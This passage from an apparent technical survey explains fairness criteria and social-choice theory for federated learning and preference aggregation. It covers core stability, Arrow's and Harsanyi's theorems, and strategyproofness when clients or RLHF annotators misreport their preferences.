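A different approach is to ask whether any group of clients has grounds to object to a model. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, call a model θ core stable if there is no coalition S and alternative model θ′ such that

(|S|/n) u_i(θ′) ≥ u_i(θ) for every client i in S,

with strict inequality for at least one of them. A third of the clients can thus block a model only if another would at least triple their utilities. The factor |S|/n works like a lottery in which the coalition gets its preferred model with a probability equal to its share of the clients, and otherwise gets nothing.

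Core-stable models are Pareto optimal because a coalition of all n clients can block any dominated model. A single client can also block any model that gives it less than 1/n of its best possible utility, so core stability guarantees each client at least that fraction. The guarantee is meaningful with three clients but close to zero with a million phones.

Such a model exists if the set of parameters is closed, bounded and convex, utilities are continuous, and every weighted sum of utilities has a convex set of maximisers. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a model θ for which d = θ maximises Σ_i u_i(d)/u_i(θ) over all models d. The sum is n at d = θ, so no model can bring it above n. A coalition S could block θ only with a model d for which u_i(d)/u_i(θ) is at least n/|S| for every member and higher for at least one, which would push the sum above n.

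When losses are convex, as in linear and logistic regression, the Nash solution, which maximises the product of utilities, is core-stable. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues' algorithm, CoreFed, finds this model by dividing each client's update by that client's current utility. For neural networks, they prove only approximate core stability, and only against models with similar parameters. In a weighted version, a coalition's share of the total weight replaces |S|/n.

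In the running example, with utility 1 − loss, the core is surprisingly large. It runs from t = 0.1 to about 0.65 and contains every model selected by the rules above. The majority's ideal, t = 0.1, is core stable even though B's regret there is the highest on the Pareto front. B's utility there is 0.35, which is more than a third of its best possible utility (0.84/3 = 0.28), so B cannot block alone. A1 and A2 would not join B because they already have their best possible model. B's own ideal, t = 0.8, is not core stable, because A1 and A2 get 0.42 there and two-thirds of their best utility is 0.61.

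This depends on where we set the zero point of utility, just as the Nash solution does. If we define utility as 0.8 − loss, B gets 0.15 at t = 0.1 and could get up to 0.64. B's 0.15 is less than a third of that maximum (0.21), so B can now block the majority's ideal.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that core stability is robust to clients with bad data. Suppose one model gives three clients losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives them 10, 10 and 900. Minimizing either the total loss or the worst loss selects the second model, because the third client's noisy data make its loss much larger than the others'. If we measure each client's utility from its own worst possible loss, say 11, 11 and 2,000, the first two clients have utilities of 10 under the first model and 1 under the second, so they can block the second. If we instead measure everyone's utility from 2,000, they cannot block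 it, and the second model also has the higher Nash product. The protection therefore depends on measuring each client's utility from its own worst loss, but the settings listed for their main experiments use one constant per dataset.

The proportional veto core uses clients' rankings of the alternatives instead of utilities. In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), a given percentage of the clients can veto the same percentage of the alternatives. Earlier work had extended the idea to federated learning. If the alternatives are all values of t from 0 to 1, B can veto the lowest third and A1 and A2 can veto the highest two-thirds, which leaves only values close to 0.333. If they run from 0 to 2, anything between about 0.13 and 0.67 remains. Someone therefore has to decide which models to include as alternatives and how to count them.

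### What the experiments of 2019 to 2022 found

Li and colleagues reported that q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy across devices by an average of 45% without changing average accuracy. A later comparison by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable. They divided three image datasets among 10 or 20 clients. For a next-letter prediction task, they gave each of 20 clients the lines of one Shakespeare character. The table shows the mean accuracy across clients, followed by the accuracy of the worst-served 10%, both averaged over three runs.

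| Dataset | FedAvg | AFL | q-FFL | PropFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6%, 53.5% | 64.3%, 56.2% | 57.3%, 47.3% | 64.8%, 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.9%, 25.3% | 30.3%, 25.5% | 28.5%, 23.3% | 31.8%, 28.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 16.1%, 11.8% | 16.4%, 12.3% | 18.8%, 13.1% | 18.0%, 13.5% |
| Shakespeare | 50.5%, 48.3% | 52.5%, 50.1% | 50.7%, 48.8% | 52.3%, 49.8% |

PropFair did best for the worst-off on the image datasets, and AFL did so on Shakespeare. FedAvg, the utilitarian algorithm, never had the highest mean accuracy. It would always have had it if every algorithm had reached the optimum of its own formula and training loss had tracked accuracy on new data. Zhang and colleagues suspect optimisation problems. The results are therefore better evidence of which formulas train well than of how much mean accuracy is lost by pursuing fairness.

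Ray Chaudhury and colleagues' experiments raise the same doubt, since CoreFed had a higher average utility than FedAvg in all six reported comparisons. The gap was largest when three clients trained the image network VGG-11. FedAvg gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, and CoreFed gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. The first client alone could have blocked FedAvg's model. On the Adult census data, all three clients preferred CoreFed's model, but in the other four comparisons no coalition could have used CoreFed's model to block FedAvg's.

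In one of the six comparisons, some clients' images had added noise. CoreFed raised the noisiest client's utility from 1.42 to 1.95 and slightly lowered the other two clients' utilities. This shifts the model towards the client with the worst data, which Ray Chaudhury and colleagues had criticized the egalitarian rule for doing, though it may still be a good outcome.

Zhang and colleagues and Ray Chaudhury and colleagues each used at most 20 clients. In their experiments and in those on q-FFL, the clients differed in their data but not in their preference weights, so the results do not show how the rules handle A1, A2 and B.

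### Choosing whose preferences to collect

A welfare function can also be used before training to decide whose preferences are worth collecting. Language models can predict how a person would compare two answers, but they do so more accurately for some people than for others. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that finding the best single policy for the average user can require knowing which kind of person gave each judgement, and that this information is often missing.

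In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues, in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), proposed welfare-aware preference acquisition, or WAPA. It begins with AI-generated labels for every comparison and spends a limited budget on replacing some of them with human ones. Person i's utility U_i is one minus the average squared error of their labels, where a human label counts as having no error. WAPA maximises

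Σ_i w_i (U_i + ε)^ρ/ρ,

with a logarithm at ρ = 0. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum of utilities, and a sufficiently negative ρ protects the person with the lowest utility. Other language models estimate the error in each label, and the algorithm repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare. The gain is roughly proportional to

(estimated error) × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ−1).

Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure finds the exact maximum of the estimated welfare if the models' predictions stay fixed. With their settings, ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, a person with a utility of 0.75 gets about 27% more priority than one with 0.80.

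The main experiments used four collections of invented personas with synthetic preferences, and simulated human labelling of 20% of the comparisons by revealing the dataset's own labels. Average utility was about three percentage points higher with WAPA's labels than with the best competing method's, and 3.2 to 4.6 points higher for the worst-served 10%. Ding and colleagues then trained a small language model on the labels with a target group's weight doubled and ρ = −5. Its predictions of people's preferences recovered 75% to 86% of the average gain from labelling everything correctly.

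Most of this benefit came from finding the labels most likely to be wrong, not from the shape of the welfare function. With equal weights, changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised the label quality of the worst-served 10% by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. By contrast, doubling the target group's weight at ρ = 1 raised that group's label quality by 9 to 10 points and lowered everyone else's. These differences nearly disappeared after training. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues tried four welfare settings, none of their measures varied by more than 0.13 points for people seen in training, while WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points.

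In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked answers for 96 combinations of persona and prompt, with 1 as the best rank. The model trained on WAPA's labels had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.31 for full labelling and 2.75 for random selection. WAPA's utilities share a unit because they all measure prediction error. But that error only reflects how accurately the training labels represent a person, so someone can have perfect labels and still get a shared model that suits other people better.

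## Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems applied to learned models

Most welfare functions compare one client's loss with another's, and those comparisons are hard to defend. Without those comparisons, we know only how each client ranks the models. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows how little a group can do with rankings alone. John Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about how people and groups should choose between risky options.

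### A majority cycle among three models

Suppose a server has trained three models, and each of three clients cares about only one objective. The scores are rewards, so higher is better.

| | Objective 1 (client 1) | Objective 2 (client 2) | Objective 3 (client 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Clients 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, clients 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and clients 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Whichever model the server deploys, two of the three clients would vote to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

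A cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the winner. If the clients vote on two of the models and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins. A server that accepted any change most clients preferred could go from X to Z to Y and back to X forever.

### Arrow's conditions

In 1950, Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, used the same kind of cycle to introduce a more general question: is there a better way to turn individual rankings into a group ranking? The conditions of the theorem have since settled into a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out. Take a finite group of at least two people and at least three alternatives. A procedure receives everyone's ranking, with ties allowed, and should meet five conditions:

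- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

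Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five. Majority voting fails only on social ordering, as the three models show.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends such axioms as a vocabulary for auditing learned systems. A federation has more than two alternatives, since every setting of the parameters is a different model. Weak Pareto is also hard to reject, although an algorithm that uses only the objectives can violate it, as when it stops at t = 0.05 in the running example.

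Asking a federation to choose one good model, instead of ranking all possible models, is less help against Arrow's impossibility than one would hope. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) cites a proof that the same impossibility arises even if the group's choices need not be consistent with one another.

A milder change requires only that strict group preferences be transitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that this leaves only oligarchies. The group strictly prefers one option to another if all the oligarchs do, and any single oligarch can block a strict preference. If every client is an oligarch, all Pareto-optimal models tie. MGDA on the clients' losses works similarly, since any participating client can block a move.

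Non-dictatorship fails if clients vote in proportion to their data and one client has more than half of the data. When B holds ten times as many examples as each of A1 and A2, it has 10 of the 12 votes and always wins. FedAvg gives B the same share of the weight but averages instead of taking a vote, so it stops at t = 0.68, short of B's ideal of 0.8.

Independence seems reasonable because the set of models a server has trained is partly accidental. Dividing each client's loss by its range violates it, and so does the Borda rule, which scores models by their positions in the rankings. But how voters rank a third option can carry useful information. Gerry Mackie's example is the 2000 US presidential election, where independence would require comparing Bush with Gore without looking at how voters ranked Nader, who also ran.

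A federation can more easily challenge the two remaining assumptions, which are that clients supply only rankings and that any combination of rankings is possible.

### Using losses instead of rankings

Suppose model X's score on objective 3 rises from 2 to 2.5. No client's ranking changes, so the majority cycle remains, but X now has the highest total, 6.5 compared with 6 for each of the others. Adding scores can therefore pick a winner when majority voting on rankings can't.

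However, the totals are meaningful only if the clients' units are comparable. If a change of units doubled client 2's scores, Y would win instead. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds with numerical utilities unless we can compare them between people. Knowing who is worse off, even without knowing by how much, is enough to escape it. The egalitarian rule needs only that knowledge, while the utilitarian sum requires comparing gains and losses between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer, comparable information the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

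The comparisons can be rough. Sen's example is that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' total loss, even if we can't put everyone's utility on an exact common scale. Suppose we use the improved model X and count one unit of client 2's score as k units of the others'. The totals are 5.5 + k for X, 3 + 3k for Y and 4 + 2k for Z. X wins whenever k is below 1.25, so we don't need to know k exactly.

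Clients could also grade models on a shared scale, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and the server could rank the models by their median grades. With an odd number of clients, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a closely related impossibility result applies if people's thresholds for each grade differ widely.

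Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, because the theorem assumes that we can't compare different people's preferences and that the procedure must discourage strategic voting. However, discouraging strategic voting is not one of Arrow's conditions. The assumption that preferences can't be compared is about the people, so better software does not remove it.

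### One trade-off or several

Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options on a line so that each person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a ranking without cycles. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are put in order along the line.

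Preferences in the running example are single-peaked, and the majority winner is t = 0.1, the ideal of A1 and A2. Total regret there is 0.49, all of it B's, compared with 0.327 at the utilitarian t = 0.333. The winner would still be 0.1 if B's ideal were 0.2 instead of 0.8, because majority voting does not measure how much B loses.

An even number of clients can produce ties. If two clients have their ideal at 0.1 and two at 0.8, no value between those two beats any other. Hervé Moulin proposed adding a "phantom" voter with fixed preferences. A phantom with its ideal at 0.5 would make 0.5 the winner, so whoever sets the phantom's preferences breaks the tie.

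A neural network's trade-offs may not be so regular. For a client that gives slowness a weight of 0.55, the weighted losses of the three drone models are 0.45 for the fast one, 0.6 for the middling one and 0.55 for the frugal one. The client ranks the middling model last, so the client's preferences are not single-peaked along the line from fast to frugal.

Majority voting still works here, because the clients share two losses and differ only in their weights. A client with weight w on loss a and 1−w on loss b prefers model x to model y if

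w(a_x − a_y) + (1−w)(b_x − b_y) < 0.

The left side is linear in w, so it changes sign at most once as w goes from 0 to 1. If the client with the median weight prefers x, then so do all the clients with lower weights or all those with higher weights. Together with the median client, they form a majority when the number of clients is odd. The median client's favourite model therefore can't lose a majority vote, whatever the shape of the front. This argument fails if the clients have different losses because their data differ.

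It also fails with more than two objectives, as the cycle among X, Y and Z shows. The same problem can arise when the choice is among all models with two parameters. Suppose three clients have ideals at the corners of a triangle, and each client's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. The lines along the triangle's three sides have no point in common, so for any model θ, at least one of them doesn't pass through θ. Moving θ straight towards that line brings it closer to both of the ideals on it, so two of the three clients prefer the new model. The same argument applies to the new model, so no model can win against all the others.

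Sen notes that majority rule is thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each wants only a bigger share. The same happens if three clients vote on how to split a fine-tuning budget and each wants only more for itself. One majority prefers (60%, 0%, 40%) to (50%, 50%, 0%), another prefers (0%, 40%, 60%) to (60%, 0%, 40%), and a third prefers (50%, 50%, 0%) to (0%, 40%, 60%), which completes a cycle. Agreement is more likely when clients care about the same one or two things.

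### Treating objectives as voters

The table of scores could also describe a single client that cares about all three objectives. If it prefers whichever model is better on most of them, its preferences form a cycle. Kenneth May offered this explanation in 1954 for cyclical preferences observed in experiments.

The arithmetic is the same as with three clients, but Arrow's conditions are less convincing when the voters are objectives. Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion's ranking is fixed, while a person's can change, so a procedure need not handle other rankings from that criterion. Likewise, a loss function on a fixed dataset ranks any two models in only one way. It is also not undemocratic for a hospital to always put safety first, even though this makes safety a "dictator" in Arrow's sense.

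A fixed ranking does not remove the difficulty by itself. In 1976, Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single set of rankings. They replaced independence with a rule that the group must treat two pairs of options alike if the pattern of rankings is the same for both. A client avoids this difficulty among its own objectives because it can specify how much of one it would give up for another, as A1 does with its weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but nobody is in an equivalent position to specify trade-offs between clients.

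### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from assumptions about risk. The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes, such as a one-in-three chance of getting model X. It has four premises, which Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, discusses for learning agents:

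1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They rank all lotteries without cycles, and small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference. They also satisfy independence: if someone prefers p to q, they prefer a gamble between p and r to a gamble between q and r at the same odds.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is Pareto indifference.
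4. Everyone uses the same probabilities, and so does the group.

The axioms imply that each person maximises the expected value of some utility function V_i, and that the group does the same with a function V. Harsanyi's conclusion is that

V = c + Σ_i w_i V_i,

for some constant c and weights w_i.

Because of Pareto indifference, V can depend only on the individual utilities. If we choose between two lotteries at random, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two lotteries, weighted by their probabilities, and the group's must be too. V therefore preserves weighted averages, so it must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

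The premises don't determine the weights, which can even be negative. Pitis chose Pareto indifference partly to let a group count a sociopath's preferences against an option. A stronger condition, that the group must prefer p to q if somebody does and nobody prefers q, makes all the weights positive. In the running example, positive weights can lead to any t between 0.1 and 0.8, a range barely narrower than the one that remained after ruling out dominated choices.

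The weights also depend on the units of each person's utility. Harsanyi gave a separate argument for equal weights, which the essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. He argued that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The expected utility of that gamble is the mean of everyone's utilities. To evaluate it, the judge must compare being A1 with being B, so the argument needs comparisons between people, which Arrow did not use.

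### Fair lotteries and the meaning of utility

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to groups. Suppose one drone operator cares only about speed and another only about energy, and each has a loss of 0 under the model they prefer and 1 under the other. With equal weights, the fast model and the energy-saving model tie. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than deploying the fast one. Diamond thought the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. Minimising the worst expected loss also favours the toss, which lowers that loss from 1 to 0.5.

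One reply is to include the procedure in the description of the outcome. "The fast model after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the fast model by decree", and a group can prefer it without violating independence. However, the axiom then excludes less, because we can redescribe almost any apparent violation this way.

Harsanyi's defenders also object that if, after a coin toss, the group still considers the two models equally good and still prefers a toss to either, it should toss again and would never deploy a model. The group can avoid this by taking into account that it has already held a fair lottery, but its preferences then depend on the past.

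Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem represent choices between lotteries, so they partly reflect attitudes to risk and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose each client's welfare falls in proportion to its loss, but clients are cautious and judge lotteries by their expected squared loss. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the group then minimizes a weighted sum of squared losses, as q-FFL does with q = 1. With equal weights, it prefers losses of (0.45, 0.45), whose squares add up to 0.405, to losses of (0.1, 0.7), whose squares add up to 0.50. But total welfare is higher with (0.1, 0.7), because the losses themselves add up to 0.8 instead of 0.9, so the group's choice does not maximize total welfare.

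A common answer is that we have no better scale for welfare, and that the risks people will take for something are good evidence of how much it matters to them. Critics reply that one person can be more cautious than another without having more at stake. Whichever view is right, the theorem supports adding up plain losses in a federation only if clients judge risky options by their expected loss. One could check this by asking them to choose between a certain loss of 0.5 and a coin toss between 0.2 and 0.7. The toss has the lower expected loss (0.45), but a client who judges by squared loss would refuse it.

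### Clients with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem depends on the premise that people share the same probabilities. In 1995, Philippe Mongin showed that if people's beliefs and utilities both differ enough, a group can't maximise expected utility with beliefs of its own and also respect unanimous preferences, unless it follows one person.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer this plan.

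No fixed weights produce this result. A robot that sees the cake and maximises a weighted sum, with weight r on Alice, gives everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice if r is above 2/3. The cake's colour can affect the robot's choice only when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie, and no way of breaking those ties gives both people 27.

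Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must evaluate each person's utility using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person assigned to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights keep their initial proportions and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

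These shifts can be large. If one client assigned a probability of 60% to each of ten observations and another assigned 50%, equal weights would become about 86% and 14%. A client that forecast slightly worse would then have little influence on what the system does, even on matters unrelated to the forecast.

Whether a shared system should settle such bets is debatable. The plan that both Alice and Bob prefer yields a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake yields 40. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each of them can expect only 15 from the bet. Pitis similarly criticises a related scheme for giving socially worse results if the agent knows more than the people it serves, and concludes that effort should go into reconciling their beliefs. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so reconciliation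 has failed.

Clients in a federation hold different data, so they may well make different forecasts. In the example behind AFL, phone owners could disagree about who will eventually use the model. But two hospitals with different patients can agree on all the facts about both groups, and their different losses then reflect different needs. If clients disagree only because each has seen a small sample, training a model together may bring their forecasts closer. Fixed weights are a problem only for the disagreement that remains.

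### Clients with different time preferences

Some shared models make a series of decisions, and their clients may differ in how much they value future rewards. One drone operator might want as many deliveries as possible today, while another wants the batteries to last for years. Reinforcement learning represents this preference with a discount factor. A factor of 0.9 means a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later.

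Pitis illustrates the difficulty with one agent that has two objectives, work and play. Each day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and each day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

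The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and postpones work again. It therefore always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the individual and group preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, every objective affects the group preference, and the plan chosen today for tomorrow must still be the best one tomorrow. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no single Markovian reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) meets these requirements.

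The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. Both weights start at 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It has to store only one extra number per objective.

This makes the agent consistent by basing all its later behaviour on its initial preferences. Pitis therefore suggests mixing some of the current weights back in at each step. In a version of the example where tastes change over ten steps, retaining 90% of the old weights each time gave the first decision-maker a value of 3.105, out of a maximum of 3.2, and still let later behaviour follow the new tastes. None of this affects a model that makes unrelated one-off predictions, such as a keyboard that suggests the next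 word.

### Goals that no single reward expresses

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which multi-objective goals a single Markovian reward can express when all objectives share the same discount factor. The reward must rank every policy as the goal does. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters.

They prove that only goals equivalent to a weighted sum of the individual rewards pass this test. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but it allows infinitely many possible histories and covers only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

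Maximin ranks policies by their lowest expected reward on any objective. A single summed reward can't reproduce this ranking unless the same objective has the lowest expected reward, or ties for lowest, under every policy. Suppose that at each step an agent can earn one unit for client 1 or one unit for client 2. Under maximin, the best policy is to split the steps evenly. If the summed reward weights the clients unequally, the best policy is to give everything to the client with the larger weight. If it weights them equally, every policy earns the same total, so an even split ranks no higher than a lopsided one.

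Lexicographic goals put one objective first and use the next only to break ties. They also fail if at least two of the objectives each rank some policies above others, and their rankings are neither identical nor exactly opposite. Maximising speed within an energy budget fails too, unless the budget makes no difference or the two objectives rank all policies alike.

A weaker test would require only that a chosen policy be optimal under the reward. Skalse and Abate show that such a reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But a designer would have to know the desired policy to write that reward.

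Training can still optimize for goals that fail the stricter test. Skalse and Abate propose estimating the expected reward on each objective separately and following the gradient of a smooth function of those estimates, such as a soft version of the minimum. Each step then follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that change during training, as in q-FFL and PropFair.

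## When participants misreport their preferences

The welfare functions and voting rules above treat clients' reports as truthful. That is a strong assumption in a federation, because preference weights are private and the server sees only the updates or scores computed from them. If a client trains on false weights, its updates look exactly like those of an honest client with those weights.

### Exaggeration under averaging

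Suppose B in the running example claims to care only about the second objective. Its reported ideal rises from 0.8 to 1, and the averaged model moves from 0.333 to (0.1 + 0.1 + 1)/3 = 0.4. B's regret falls from 0.218 to 0.16, while the regrets of A1 and A2 each rise from 0.054 to 0.09.

B can gain more by tampering with its updates. If it multiplies every gradient by three, it counts as three clients and t settles at 0.52. If it sends the updates of a client whose ideal is 2.2, t settles at exactly 0.8.

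A1 and A2 can exaggerate too. If all three clients claim the most extreme weights allowed, the reported ideals are 0, 0 and 1, and t is 0.333 again. This matches the honest result only by coincidence: if B's ideal were 0.5, honest averaging would give 0.233, but universal exaggeration would still give 0.333. Once everyone exaggerates, the model depends on how many clients want to move it in each direction, not on how far. If reports have no limits, each side can always exaggerate more than the other, and there is no stable outcome.

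Clients whose data differ have the same incentive to misreport even if they agree on the objectives. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one of four clients triples its gradients, which lowers its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises another client's from 3.69 to 5.39. The paper also studies clients who estimate an average together and can all scale their reports. When there are many clients, they exaggerate on average, and everyone ends up with a larger error.

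A client that needs other clients' data can gain only so much by exaggerating. According to *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021), a client that amplifies its gradients without limit ends up with the model it would have trained alone. Strong amplification therefore suits atypical clients with plenty of data. Competitors may also manipulate their updates to damage their rivals' models, a behavior modeled in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023).

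### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever get an outcome it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that very few voting rules have this property. Their theorem has three premises:

- Voters may rank the alternatives in any order.
- The rule picks one winner from the reported rankings, without using chance or money.
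- At least three alternatives can win.

Under these premises, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win.

The theorem shows that misreporting can sometimes benefit a participant, but not how often. Suppose three clients rank four models, and the Borda rule gives each model 3, 2, 1 or 0 points per ranking. Two clients rank them P, Q, R, S, and the third ranks them Q, P, R, S. P beats Q by 8 points to 7. If the third client moves P to the bottom of its ranking, P drops to 6 points and Q wins. The example matters for language models because, under idealised conditions, the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

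To do better, a designer has to drop one of the premises by restricting the preferences that clients can have, randomizing the outcome, or charging for influence.

### Median rules

If preferences are single-peaked, the server can ask each client for its ideal value and choose the median. B then has no reason to lie, because the median of 0.1, 0.1 and any third number is 0.1. More generally, a client whose ideal lies above the median changes nothing by reporting a different value above it. Reporting a value below the median can only push the result down, further from the client's ideal.

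As with majority voting, the drawback is that B's preference has no effect on the model. Total regret is 1.5 times what it is under honest averaging. With squared-distance losses like these, the median never more than doubles total regret, because the mean minimises the total and the median is always within one standard deviation of the mean.

The server can also add Moulin's phantom voters to the clients' reports before taking the median. Moulin proved in 1980 that such medians are the only strategyproof rules among those that use only the reported ideals and treat all clients alike. Phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 would move the result in the example from 0.1 to 0.333, which is also what three exaggerating clients reach under averaging. B would then have some influence, but it would get the same result with any ideal above 1/3.

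Choosing one client at random and using its ideal is also strategyproof. It gives B a chance of getting its own ideal, but doubles expected total regret compared with averaging honest reports.

| Rule | t | Regret of A1 and of A2 | Regret of B | Total regret | Can lying help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 0.333 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.327 | Yes |
| Average, B exaggerates its weights | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.34 | Yes |
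| Median | 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | No |
| Median with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.327 | No |
| Random client's ideal | 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.163 expected | 0.327 expected | 0.653 expected | No |

### Strategic annotators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to give answers like the ones they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence that model. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and the aim is to maximise the average reward across annotators.

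In one of their examples, annotator 1 cares only about feature 1, and annotator 2 only about feature 2. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, while answer b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators report honestly, a wins because its total reward is 1 and b's is 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as annotator 2 likes it, that feature cancels out and b wins. Annotator 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and annotator 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. Under an existing method for maximising average reward, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, reduce the average from near its maximum to near zero.

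Their main negative result is that any strategyproof algorithm for k annotators achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. The proof turns the algorithm into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the algorithm must either obey one annotator or choose between two fixed options. Obeying one annotator can greatly reduce the average reward. Suppose each of three people has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, while a fourth answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing one person's favourite yields an average of 0.33, while the fourth answer would yield 0.99.

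The paper's algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this bound by restricting the problem. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward given the uncertainty in the estimates. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, an annotator can gain at most order √(d/n) by lying, if each annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies well. If all k annotators are honest, the loss in average reward is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of coverage quality.

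The guarantee requires that a policy can set each feature's average level independently. If the features are the objectives themselves, this assumes that the objectives don't conflict, because one policy could then maximize all of them. The √(d/k) term also relies on the median approaching the mean as more annotators join. If two-thirds of the annotators resemble A1 and a third resemble B, the median stays with the majority however large the group becomes.

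*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) uses chance instead. It considers a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, serving people whose utilities are linear in fixed features. Everyone votes on each choice, and gaining votes never makes an option less likely to be chosen. The paper proves that every rule of this kind is strategyproof. One such rule picks a random person for each choice and follows that person's vote.

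These rules prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. If a few people care a great deal and most slightly prefer the opposite, the system will mostly follow the majority. The paper proves that picking people at random can therefore achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. On the paper's four datasets of real human preferences, random picking lost only a limited share of that welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

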